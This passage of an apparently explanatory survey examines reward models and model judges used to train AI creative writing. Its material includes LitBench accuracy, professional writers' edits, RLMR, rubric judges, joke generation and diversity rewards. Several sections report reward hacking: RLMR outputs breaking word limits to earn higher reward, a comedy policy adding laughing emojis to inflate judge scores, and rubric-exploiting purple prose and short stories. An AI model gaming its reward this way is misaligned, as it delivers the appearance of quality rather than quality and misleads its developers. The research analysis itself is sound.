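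The 78% is the reward model's agreement with the combined votes of many readers, while the 56.4% counts the choices of individual raters, who often disagree with one another. If 56.4% of raters had preferred the model's favourite in every pair, the model would have matched the majority every time. The raters were also a different audience from the forum's voters. The team could have separated these effects by asking the same raters to judge some of the human-written test pairs. On *New Yorker* captions, paid crowd workers matched the voters' ranking only about 60% of the time.

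But noisy raters can't explain the whole drop, because the test compared stories with very different reward model scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, which is four times the average gap between two random stories. A reward model that measures quality even roughly should easily identify the better story in such a pair.

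A rough calculation suggests that the reward model's scores were only weakly related to the quality of the GPT stories. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, an accuracy of 78% on random pairs implies a correlation of 0.77 between the score and true quality. For the GPT stories, the 56.4% implies a correlation of only 0.05 if raters always recognised the better story. If raters could pick the better of two random stories only 60% of the time, the correlation would still be only about 0.15. With correlations of 0.05 to 0.15, the reward model would be right on 52–55% of random pairs of GPT stories.

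Other tests gave similar results. Fein and colleagues tried the reward model on five sets of writing comparisons from another project, mostly of model-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller drop in 2022, when their model's scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.58 for human-written stories and 0.34 for machine-written ones.

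The most likely reason is that people's stories differ in ways that GPT's do not. On the forum, one reply may be a clever joke and another a confusing story with six characters, and a reward model can learn to tell them apart. Sixty-four GPT stories for one prompt are probably all fluent and easy to follow, and may share the same kind of twist. The reward model may never have learned from the forum's stories to detect the remaining differences, such as whether an image is fresh or a stock phrase. Zhang and colleagues' caption model had the same weakness because it was also trained only on human writing.

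The 56.4% is probably better than chance. The raters made between 400 and 520 choices, so a result this high would be unlikely by luck if every choice were independent. But there were only 40 pairs, so a few unusual stories could account for much of the result. According to the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories, so an untrained judge would not have been more reliable.

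### What the drop means for training

Fein and colleagues say that their human study "paves the way" for using such reward models to improve writing. The result seems too weak for that. With a correlation of 0.77 between the reward model's scores and quality, the top-scoring story of 64 would be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.05 to 0.15, it would be only 0.1 to 0.35 better, despite requiring 64 times as much writing. Reinforcement learning would be riskier, because it would amplify any habit of GPT's that the reward model overrates.

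High accuracy on LitBench is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can train a language model to write well. *UniCreative* (2026) nevertheless uses LitBench to validate its reward model for creative writing, and calls the labels "expert-annotated", although they are ordinary readers' votes. It also measures the reward model's agreement with model judges such as GPT-4o, but the choices of the related GPT-4.1 differed from readers' on 30% of LitBench pairs.

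A better approach is to include model-written stories in both the training data and the test. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StoryAlign* after finding that existing reward models tended to score model-written stories higher than human ones. Training a policy on such scores would do little to make it write less like a model. But simply pairing human stories with model-written ones did not work well, because the reward model quickly learned to recognise superficial differences between them.

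The researchers made the differences between paired stories harder to spot. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model damaged one aspect of a human story, such as the ending, and the original counted as the winner. For another 10,000, two models continued the same human story, but only one could see how the author had continued it, and that model's continuation counted as the winner. In about 6,000 pairs of human stories, the winner was the one more people had read. A language model chose the winner in most of the remaining pairs. There were about 100,000 pairs in total.

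Few of these labels are direct human judgements, and Xia and colleagues checked some of their assumptions on only 20 examples. In a stronger final test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked all 16. The story chosen by Xia and colleagues' reward model ranked below a rival reward model's choice less than 30% of the time, which shows that their model was better than its rivals at selecting among model-written stories. Comparing its choices with random ones from the same 16 would also show how much readers gain from the selection.

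Developers could also ask readers to compare the policy's own stories, as OpenAI did for its cheerful continuations. A few thousand of these comparisons might be more useful than another million votes on human stories. Developers could hold some back to test whether the reward model can judge the writing it is supposed to improve.

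## Professional writers' edits as labels

Xia and colleagues made closely matched pairs by having a language model damage human stories. Professional writers can also make such pairs by improving a model's writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on these edits, counting each edited paragraph as better than the original. The reward model predicted professional writers' preferences far better than GPT-4o did, and writers liked the drafts it selected. But a paragraph without faults can still be unfunny or fail to move readers. Later studies also found that general readers and professionals often prefer different prose.

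An edited paragraph keeps most of the original, so the changes show where the writer saw a fault. A vote between two stories, as on Reddit, is less informative because the stories may differ in plot, tone and length, and the vote doesn't show which difference decided it. Both stories may also be bad. As early as 2019, OpenAI's team proposed collecting corrections.

### What the writers changed

The edits came from an earlier project, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024). It started with 1,057 paragraphs, mostly from *New Yorker* fiction, and used GPT-4o to turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new paragraphs from these instructions. Eighteen writers, recruited through master's programmes in creative writing, made 8,035 edits to the new paragraphs, about eight per paragraph. Writers earned $100 for each batch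 of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, so editing all 1,057 once would cost roughly $4,200.

The researchers first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and describe the problems in their own words, then merged the 50 descriptions into seven categories of fault. In the main study, awkward wording accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%, although the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés. The other categories were purple prose (ornate writing that conveys little), a lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses. The proportions were similar for all three models.

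In one paragraph, a friend called Z. gets drunk. The model compared his slurred words to a sloppy melody and had the narrator exchange a knowing glance with another friend, N., while their concern simmered. The writer replaced this with short, plain sentences in which Z. drinks more and laughs more loudly, and the narrator looks at N. and realises that they will have to take care of him.

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. One writer's median score for the original paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers put the scores on a common scale using each person's average and spread. A paragraph about someone waiting in a car during a storm went from 3.3 to 7.0 after a writer cut several parts, including a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat. The second score may be too high because the writers were scoring their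 own edits.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they marked scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, but only 0.23 when the writers also had to name the same fault. One writer called a phrase about numbers glaring back "like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and another called it needless exposition, and it could easily be both. The location of a fault is therefore a more reliable label than its category.

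### Is the edited version really better?

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their central assumption by having 12 of the same writers rank three versions of each paragraph: the model's original, a writer's edit and a language model's edit. The writers didn't know where each version came from, and none ranked a paragraph they had worked on before. In 600 rankings, the writer's edit came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time.

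Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average ranks imply that a judge would prefer the writer's edit to the original in about five cases out of six. That is reliable for a creative-writing label, but training treats the label as correct every time. The judges had also learned the same list of faults as the editors, so the test shows that professional writers agree with one another about the edits, but not that other readers would agree with them.

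### The reward model and its benchmark

For the reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues used a version of the collection with 1,282 pairs, 1,000 of them for training. Their best model started from ModernBERT-Large, a network that processes text but does not generate it. They trained it jointly to predict a single paragraph's score and to pick the edited version from a pair. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first paragraph.

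They tested it on the Writing Quality benchmark, which combines 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The table compares the reward model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. For Pangram, they counted the text it rated as less machine-written as its choice.

| Comparison | Reward model | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors and model imitations | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% |
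| *New Yorker* stories and model stories | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Model paragraphs, edited and unedited | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Model answers, judged by website visitors | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | 74.3% | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The reward model's 74% average depends heavily on the first row, where the "right" answer is always the human author's text. A detector that only distinguished human from AI writing would get every one of those pairs right, regardless of quality. Without that row, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, so the reward model's lead shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

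The third row is better evidence, because every text in it began as a model's paragraph and three writers voted on which version was better. The reward model did much better than the detector there, so it had learned more than how to detect machine-written text. GPT-4o and o3 more often chose the version that the professional writers liked less. GPT-4o did even worse in the first row, scoring 7.5%. It chose the imitation over the *New Yorker* author's text more than nine times out of ten, and it had written half of the imitations itself. Giving it five worked examples raised its average to 54.3%. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier.

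A version trained only on the writers' scores averaged 73.4%, compared with 67.7% for one trained only on pairs. Nearly all of the difference came from the second row, which has only 72 distinct pairs, so this is weak evidence against the usual advice to collect comparisons.

### Keeping the best of twenty edits

The team then used the reward model to improve new writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to follow the writers' procedure of listing the weak passages, proposing a replacement for each and putting the replacements into the paragraph. For each of 100 first drafts, the fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions. The researchers discarded any that scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one.

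Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, the highest-scoring edit and a random one of the remaining edits, with three writers judging each set. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one, where 1 is best. Editing alone therefore helped a little, and choosing the edit by its score helped a lot more.

The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of all comparisons, and in 72.2% of those where the scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scored text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points. The LitBench reward model did worse on GPT stories, probably partly because it was trained only on human-written ones.

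In one set, a narrator recalls handing a first novel to their father, who predicts literary greatness. The draft, which scored 3.30, ends by describing the father's belief as a compass that gently reminds the narrator of the past and future. The random edit scored 4.43. The best edit, which ends with the narrator swearing they can still hear him, scored 6.84.

Choosing one of 20 edits is fairly light optimisation. The team did not train a policy with reinforcement learning against the score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would remain reliable under stronger optimisation.

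### Faultless prose can still fail

When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2. The reward model may therefore mostly measure how few faults remain. Lange's policy wrote the caption "I think I'll pass on the helmet" for a knight at a tailor's. The caption is short and clear and contains no cliché, so an editor with the list of seven faults would have little to correct, but it isn't funny. The list has no category for a joke that fails or a story that leaves the reader unmoved.

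Repairs may help more with sadness. If a model followed the sentence about the man who pays a woman's phone bill with "The weight of his grief was unbearable", a good editor would cut the explanation and let readers infer the loss. The cut would help only because the first sentence was already sad.

Some edits in the collection go further. In one, a model had given a character "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words" between her and others. The writer changed the reprieve into time to think of what to say, because she had not told them that her boyfriend was black, which gives the scene a secret and a reason for the tension. But only 8% of edits were insertions, and about 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the original meaning, by a measure the researchers admit is fuzzy.

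The researchers also found that the reward model could not reliably score very good human writing, since it had been trained only on model paragraphs and their edits. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave 50 acclaimed authors a median of 8.9, while language models working from short prompts got 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed prompts, the newest models got about 7.0 and students 8.6. These gaps are weak evidence about quality, because the researchers had assigned high scores to human writing in advance, and a model that only detected human prose would produce similar gaps.

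They conclude that the method reduces the typical faults of machine prose, but that the result is "no where near expert quality writing". A team that wanted funny or sad writing could ask writers to edit for that quality directly, for example by making a paragraph sadder, and then check with readers that it worked. The edits would then show what made the writing funnier or sadder.

### Experts and other readers

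Editors' labels are useful only if developers want to please people who read like editors. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all current or former creative-writing students, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models wrote passages from the same instructions and samples. In blind comparisons that excluded their own work, the writers preferred the human passage by majority vote in 82.7% of pairs, while lay judges preferred it in only 44.0%.

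The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete books of 30 of the authors, without using a reward model. Both groups now preferred the model's passages, the writers in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. Imitating a large amount of excellent prose succeeded where repairing faults had not, at least for short passages in a borrowed style.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report the same experiment with 516 general readers and count individual choices instead of majorities. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage for its writing quality, with the published odds ratio in brackets.

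| Readers | Prompted models | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. When the model's passage is chosen 70% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 2.33 and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.43, so the odds ratio is 5.4.

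General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.08 for prompted models and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among trained writers. A reward model trained on general readers' choices would therefore need many people to judge each pair to learn anything reliable. It would also reward different qualities. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. The trained writers discussed voice, imagery and characters' inner lives, but they could also be swayed by fluency. On learning that a machine had written passages they liked, one admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability".

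Clichés explain only part of the writers' dislike of prompted models. The writers tended to reject passages that the AI detector Pangram flagged as machine-written, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute 16.4% of that tendency to the density of clichés. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) independently found a similar split between readers in *The Reader is the Metric*. They combined five collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two clusters. Readability and richness of vocabulary mattered most to one, mostly non-experts, while the other, mostly experts, cared most about the development of themes, variety of expression and changes in emotion. However,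 critics and lay readers had judged different collections, so some of the contrast may come from the stories. The gap between crowd workers and the editor on *New Yorker* captions is better evidence of a difference between readers, because both judged the same kinds of pairs.

The length of the passages may matter as much as who reads them. In a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, pointed out that short, isolated passages do not require a writer to stay coherent, and expected human writers to do better in longer ones.

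A study of translated novels, *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), supports that expectation. Fifteen keen readers compared human and machine translations in excerpts of about 8,000 words. They preferred the human translations, but correctly identified them in only 17 of 30 comparisons. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so that belief may explain part of their preference. The machine translations varied more in quality within a single book. Model judges favoured the machine translations, so using their scores as a reward could have trained a translation model to produce work these readers liked less.

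## Training story and joke writers on combined and model-given rewards

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model only to choose the best of 20 edits. Since 2025, other teams have used reinforcement learning to train models to write stories and jokes, which optimises the score much more strongly. Some combined a reward model with a second signal, and others replaced the human raters with a prompted language model, which is cheaper. In four of these projects, people confirmed that training improved the writing, but none of the four trained a model to write jokes.

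### Good writing that follows the brief

Someone who asks for an advertising slogan that begins with "X" and has at most 15 words wants it to be catchy and to follow those rules. A reward model trained on preferences may fail to penalise a slogan that breaks them. In an example from *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a slogan that breaks the rules scores 9.0 for writing and one that follows them scores 8.9. Training on that score alone would favour the unusable slogan.

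The team, most of whom worked at Tencent, therefore used two models. The writing reward model was a Bradley-Terry model trained on 200,000 pairs of texts, with the better text in each pair picked by people. The checker was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to list the requirements in a request and check whether the text met each one. A text passed only if it met them all.

The simplest way to combine a rule check with a writing score is to average them, but this can go wrong when most of a GRPO group breaks the rules. Suppose three of four texts fail the check and have writing scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while the fourth passes with a writing score of 0.3. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the combined scores are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65. The group's average is 0.30, so training makes the failing text that scored 0.45 more likely.

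RLMR instead subtracts a penalty, δ, from the writing score of every text that fails. It recalculates δ for each group so that all the failing texts end up at least a margin γ below the group's new average. If the group has n texts with a total score of S, and k of them fail, the highest with a score of r_max, then

δ ≥ [n(r_max + γ) − S] / (n − k)

For example, three texts score 8, 7 and 4, the text scoring 8 fails, and γ is 1. The penalty is (27 − 19)/2, or 4. The adjusted scores are 4, 7 and 4, which average 5, so training encourages only the text with 7. Without the penalty, the average would have been 6.33 and training would have encouraged the failing text most.

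If every text fails, n − k is zero and no penalty can help, because subtracting the same amount from all the scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. The researchers discarded such groups, along with groups in which all the scores were very high or very low, and drew new prompts.

The rule can also outweigh the writing score. If a failing text scores 9.0 and three passing texts score 8.9, 8.6 and 8.5, a penalty of 1.67 lowers the average to 8.33. Training then encourages all three passing texts, including the weakest.

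### What the combination achieved

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the writing on five criteria for each prompt. For the win rates, Claude Opus 4 compared each text with the reply that human experts had chosen as the best from six leading models, so low win rates are expected. ComplexBench and IFEval test how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | Writing score | Win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
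|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward model only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on the checker alone raised instruction following on ComplexBench from 74.78% to 83.94% but lowered the writing score from 6.14 to 5.73. It did not improve the score on IFEval, which tests rules such as word counts and keywords. ComplexBench, much like the checker, uses questions about each part of a request, so some of the gain may be specific to that kind of test.

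The writing reward model had the opposite effect, improving the writing score but making the model worse at following instructions. The paper's table gives the new writing score as 7.05, while its text gives 6.35. The texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and their reward rose higher than under any other method. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking, since longer texts earned higher rewards but broke word limits.

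RLMR had the best writing score and the best IFEval result. The model trained with it won about 103 of 890 comparisons (11.56%), up from 35 before training. The starting model mattered more. Qwen3-8B, a newer model a quarter of the size, won 26.64% of comparisons with the averaged reward and 31.69% with RLMR.

People also compared the outputs on 200 of the prompts. They preferred RLMR's text to text from the model trained only on writing quality in 45.5% of cases, and to text from the model trained on the average in 33.5%. The remaining cases include ties, so RLMR could have won more often than it lost even with win rates below 50%. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure, possibly because ties were counted differently.

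The raters' instructions also limit what the result can show. Raters scored content on accuracy, logic and depth, and overall performance mainly on how much editing a text would need. These criteria suit a business letter, but they are a poor measure of whether a story is moving.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the all-or-nothing checker, which Liao and colleagues justified by arguing that a text that meets only some of the requirements is as useless as one that meets none. A doctor wants to answer a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the exact opening and closing sentences. The model trained only on writing quality left out the required opening, but its letter was warm and scored 3. The model trained on the average included both sentences but put stock phrases between them, and its letter scored 2.

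### A reward model that explains its choice

Li and colleagues at Alibaba used their reward model, which had learned from screenwriters' choices, to train a story-writing model. They had first trained the reward model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons, then applied reinforcement learning using the pairs left over from that stage and further pairs on which several language models had agreed. The reward model received a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 otherwise.

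It is unclear how much of this training signal came from people. The main text says screenwriters provided the original labels, but an appendix says the preference data came from machine annotations. The test set is better documented, with 500 pairs that screenwriters labelled and explained.

On that test, reinforcement learning raised the reward model's agreement with the screenwriters from 63.1% to 68.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size, which gives a score without reasons, reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that explanations help, but a result so close to chance suggests that something was wrong with the Bradley-Terry model or its data. Fein and colleagues had found that models that gave no reasons did better on Reddit stories.

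To stabilise training, the researchers weighted each reward by the model's certainty. They measured certainty by entropy, which is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, and split the outputs at the median entropy.

| Verdict | Uncertain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The weights concentrate training on confident mistakes and on right answers that the model might easily have missed. As a side effect, they can penalise justified confidence. If every verdict in a group is right and half of them are confident, the average reward is +1, so the confident verdicts earn less than average and training makes them less likely. This also keeps the model from settling too early on one way of reasoning.

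The story writer began as a model with 72 billion parameters, which the team trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and then on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Each prompt supplied a background, character profiles and an outline. The reward model compares two stories, but GRPO needs a score for each one, so the team picked one story at random from each group as a reference. Every other story scored +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not, regardless of how much better or worse it was.

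Annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts.

| Trained writer against | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained on the Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the stories, because both writers were trained on the same novels. The lead over Gemini may come partly from those novels and from training on this kind of prompt. Without ties, the first two rows imply that the writer trained on the Bradley-Terry reward would beat the one without reinforcement learning only about 56% of the time, as one would expect from a reward model that was barely better than guessing.

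The weighting helped too. Annotators preferred the full version's stories 58.9% of the time over those of a writer trained with equal weights. The equal-weight writer's reward also fluctuated more during training.

### Replacing the raters with a prompted judge

A developer can skip the preference data and ask a language model to score each text. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a reward model by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or a friend's new car.

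They trained their reward model on 7,896 pairs of greetings, but language models chose the better greeting in each pair. One model argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third weighed the arguments and a fourth reviewed the decision. The alternative was a single prompted judge that output 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. To improve the judge's prompt, the team had one model write poor greetings that could pass for good ones, while another analysed the judge's mistakes and proposed corrections.

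Both systems could usually tell popular greetings, which users had often clicked on and copied, from unpopular ones. On 1,000 of each, the group of models was right 87.6% of the time and the single judge 85.5%. The judge was more lenient, accepting about 267 of the unpopular greetings, compared with about 127 for the group. The group's performance depended heavily on the roles in its prompts. It accepted nearly everything without the model that argued against each greeting, and recognised only 7.4% of the popular greetings without the one that argued in favour.

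Trained human evaluators then marked the writers' greetings. The table shows the share they found acceptable.

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then prompted judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Prompted judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |

People therefore confirmed that both rewards improved on fine-tuning, but not the researchers' conclusion that the judge produces better writing. The judge led by 0.4 points for common occasions and 1.2 points for the others, and both differences could be chance if each figure rests on a few hundred greetings. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model was slightly ahead. The judge's advantage was convenience, because it needed no preference pairs and worked without fine-tuning, whereas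 training on the reward model alone never converged.

The marking scheme could also hide differences in creativity, which counted for 30% of a weighted average on a scale from 1 to 3. A greeting with the lowest mark for creativity, full marks for language and 2 for everything else would average exactly 2, which was enough to pass.

### Jokes chosen by a model

*HumorGen* relied on a model to judge humour, which is riskier than using one to judge greetings because people disagree more about jokes. Two language models took on six comic roles, including a cynic, an absurdist and a "wordsmith" who made puns, and together wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry calculation turned its choices into a ranking.

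The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. One version was trained only to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt. The other two had the same training, followed by either DPO with pairs from the top five and bottom five jokes or a method called O-GRPO. The researchers also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning before the joke. The same Llama judge rated the results on 50 new headlines, using an Elo scale on which the original Qwen model scored 686.

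| Training | Joke only | Reasoning, then joke |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1145 | 1059 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 1137 | 1038 |
| Imitation, then O-GRPO | 1094 | 957 |

All of the improvement came from imitation. DPO made no clear difference, and O-GRPO made the ratings worse. Reasoning also lowered them, apparently because the models began to explain their jokes. The lowest score in the table seems to belong to the model that SaLT Lab described in its model card as the strongest in its own comparison. The lab's claim is therefore now weak evidence that GRPO can succeed where Lange's attempt failed.

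The O-GRPO result is not a fair test of reinforcement learning either, because the model never wrote new jokes during training. It was trained to imitate all 24 existing jokes, each weighted in proportion to exp(A), where A is the joke's advantage. A joke one standard deviation above average had about seven times the weight of one the same distance below. The model still learned to write both, whereas ordinary GRPO would have made the worse joke less likely.

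The researchers blame the uneven spread of the advantages. But when they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, the rating fell further, to 955. This fits the simpler explanation, because even spacing makes the weights more equal, so the model imitates more of the bad jokes.

A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked the models in nearly the same order as Llama, so the ranking does not depend on one judge's quirks. However, the two language models may share preferences that people don't have.

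The human check was too small to be conclusive. Three volunteers voted on 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of them, whereas random votes would all agree on 25%. The Llama judge matched the majority on 35 pairs. Random guessing would match about 30, give or take 4, so the paper's description, "well above chance", is too generous. The judge agreed with individual votes only 52.4% of the time.

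The pairs also covered 12 questions, with five pairs for each. Five majority votes are too few to show whether people found the trained model funnier than the original. The training may well have worked, since the judge rated the original model's jokes so poorly, but people have not confirmed it.

### Rubrics and the tricks they invite

Developers can give a judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria whose scores they add up, instead of asking for one overall verdict. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B on stories of up to 4,000 words. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, awarded up to 100 points for qualities such as voice, character depth and emotional richness, and deducted up to 151 for faults such as stock phrases, predictability and too much explanation. It could also add or deduct up to 8 points for anything the rubric missed.

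Models trained towards the positive qualities wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a deduction for overwrought language to the rubric. Shorter stories also scored too well, because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. For example, a story a quarter as long as requested kept half its reward.

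Another problem was that the policy's stories began to get similar scores, which left GRPO with little to learn from. The researchers added a published human story to each group of five. The judge scored it too, and its advantage was

α × (human story's reward − average of the policy's rewards) / standard deviation of the policy's rewards

where α rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the policy's stories average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the human story gets 0.65, the advantage is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Training then makes the human story more likely, so the policy can learn from writing it would not have produced.

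One training run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. In a blind evaluation, people clearly preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and often praised their atmosphere and voice. The comparison with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times the size, was close.

Gemini 3 Flash rated the trained model more favourably. When Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini to compare stories in pairs, the trained model got an Elo rating of 1419 and Qwen3.5-27B got 1285, a gap that corresponds to winning 68% of comparisons. The trained model had been trained on Gemini's scores, so it had probably learned some things that Gemini rates more highly than people do. Gemini also rated stories by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the published human ones. Xia and colleagues found the same bias towards machine writing in many reward models.

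A developer trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the company Moonshot, to write jokes. By the developer's account, Moonshot had improved the model's creative writing with rubrics for qualities such as clarity, engagement and tone. The developer used a similar rubric for comedy, with seven criteria that included whether a joke used specific names and whether it stuck to one premise. A smaller model scored the jokes on each criterion.

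After a few hundred steps, the policy was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji because the emojis raised the judge's scores. The developer added an eighth criterion that gave an automatic zero to any output with laugh signals, hedging or comments about the joke itself. The zero cancels any points the joke earned on other criteria, while a deduction of a few points might have left emojis worth using. A rule like this stops only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

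The same developer had tried two sources of preference pairs without success. One was comments on TikTok videos, but the most-liked were often just laughing emojis. The other was GPT-4o-mini, which wrote "funny" and "unfunny" versions of the same material. The funny ones were long and manic, while some of the unfunny ones were closer to real deadpan. The developer published samples of the final model's jokes, but no blind comparison with the earlier version.

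*Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) aims to prevent such tricks from the start. It trains a model for ordinary conversation, in which a partner may joke or complain but never asks for humour. In one version, a separate audience model estimates how likely the listener is to laugh. The researchers kept this signal apart from their checks on bad behaviour, so that a reply could not earn credit for humour through nonsense or through cues that push the audience model to predict laughter. Across 1,000 paired sessions, the combined score rose by 0.09, and the number of sessions scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. Models calculated the reward without live human judges, so a higher score does not show that people would laugh more often.

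### Why trained writers become alike

Even a reward with no errors can make a model's stories too similar, because it scores each story separately. According to *Right in the Right Way* (2026), 10% of the human stories in its data have an ominous tone. Suppose a model starts with the same share, and ominous stories earn 0.1 more reward on average. If the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.02, the exact solution for training multiplies the odds of an ominous story by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, which raises the share from 10% to 94%. Each ominous story may be slightly better than the one it replaced, but a reader who asks for ten stories should expect about nine of them to be ominous.

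The effect is stronger without a KL penalty, and GRPO can add to it by magnifying small differences in score.

The judge model's preferences can also narrow the mix of jokes before training starts. In *HumorGen*, six comic roles each supplied 16.7% of the jokes, but the Llama judge ranked puns lowest. The wordsmith's share fell to 9.0% of the jokes used for imitation and 5.0% of the preferred jokes in the DPO pairs, while the anxious overthinker's share rose to 27.5% of the preferred jokes. Taking the ten best jokes for each prompt was meant to preserve variety, and keeping only the best one would probably have removed even more puns.

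*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes much of the sameness in models' stories to training after pretraining, including instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The sameness matters most to writers who use a model to explore ideas, because asking again gives them another version of the same idea.

### Rewarding variety

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* proposes a two-stage remedy called DIVLM. The model first gets further pretraining on creative writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards groups of stories for differing in genre, style, tone and names, and requires a basic level of quality.

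With GRPO, a bonus for variety affects training only if it differs between stories in the same group. If every story gets the same bonus because the group is varied, the group's average reward rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. A developer can instead give each story a bonus based on how much it differs from the others.

For example, suppose an ominous story has a quality score of 0.8 and a comic one 0.7. A reward for quality alone would push the model towards writing only ominous stories. Now add a bonus of 0.2 times the share of the other stories that have a different tone. If nearly all the stories are ominous, a comic one earns almost 0.9 and an ominous one only slightly more than 0.8, so training encourages the comic story. As comic stories become more common, their bonus shrinks. In a large group, the two rewards are equal when a quarter of the stories are comic:

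0.7 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

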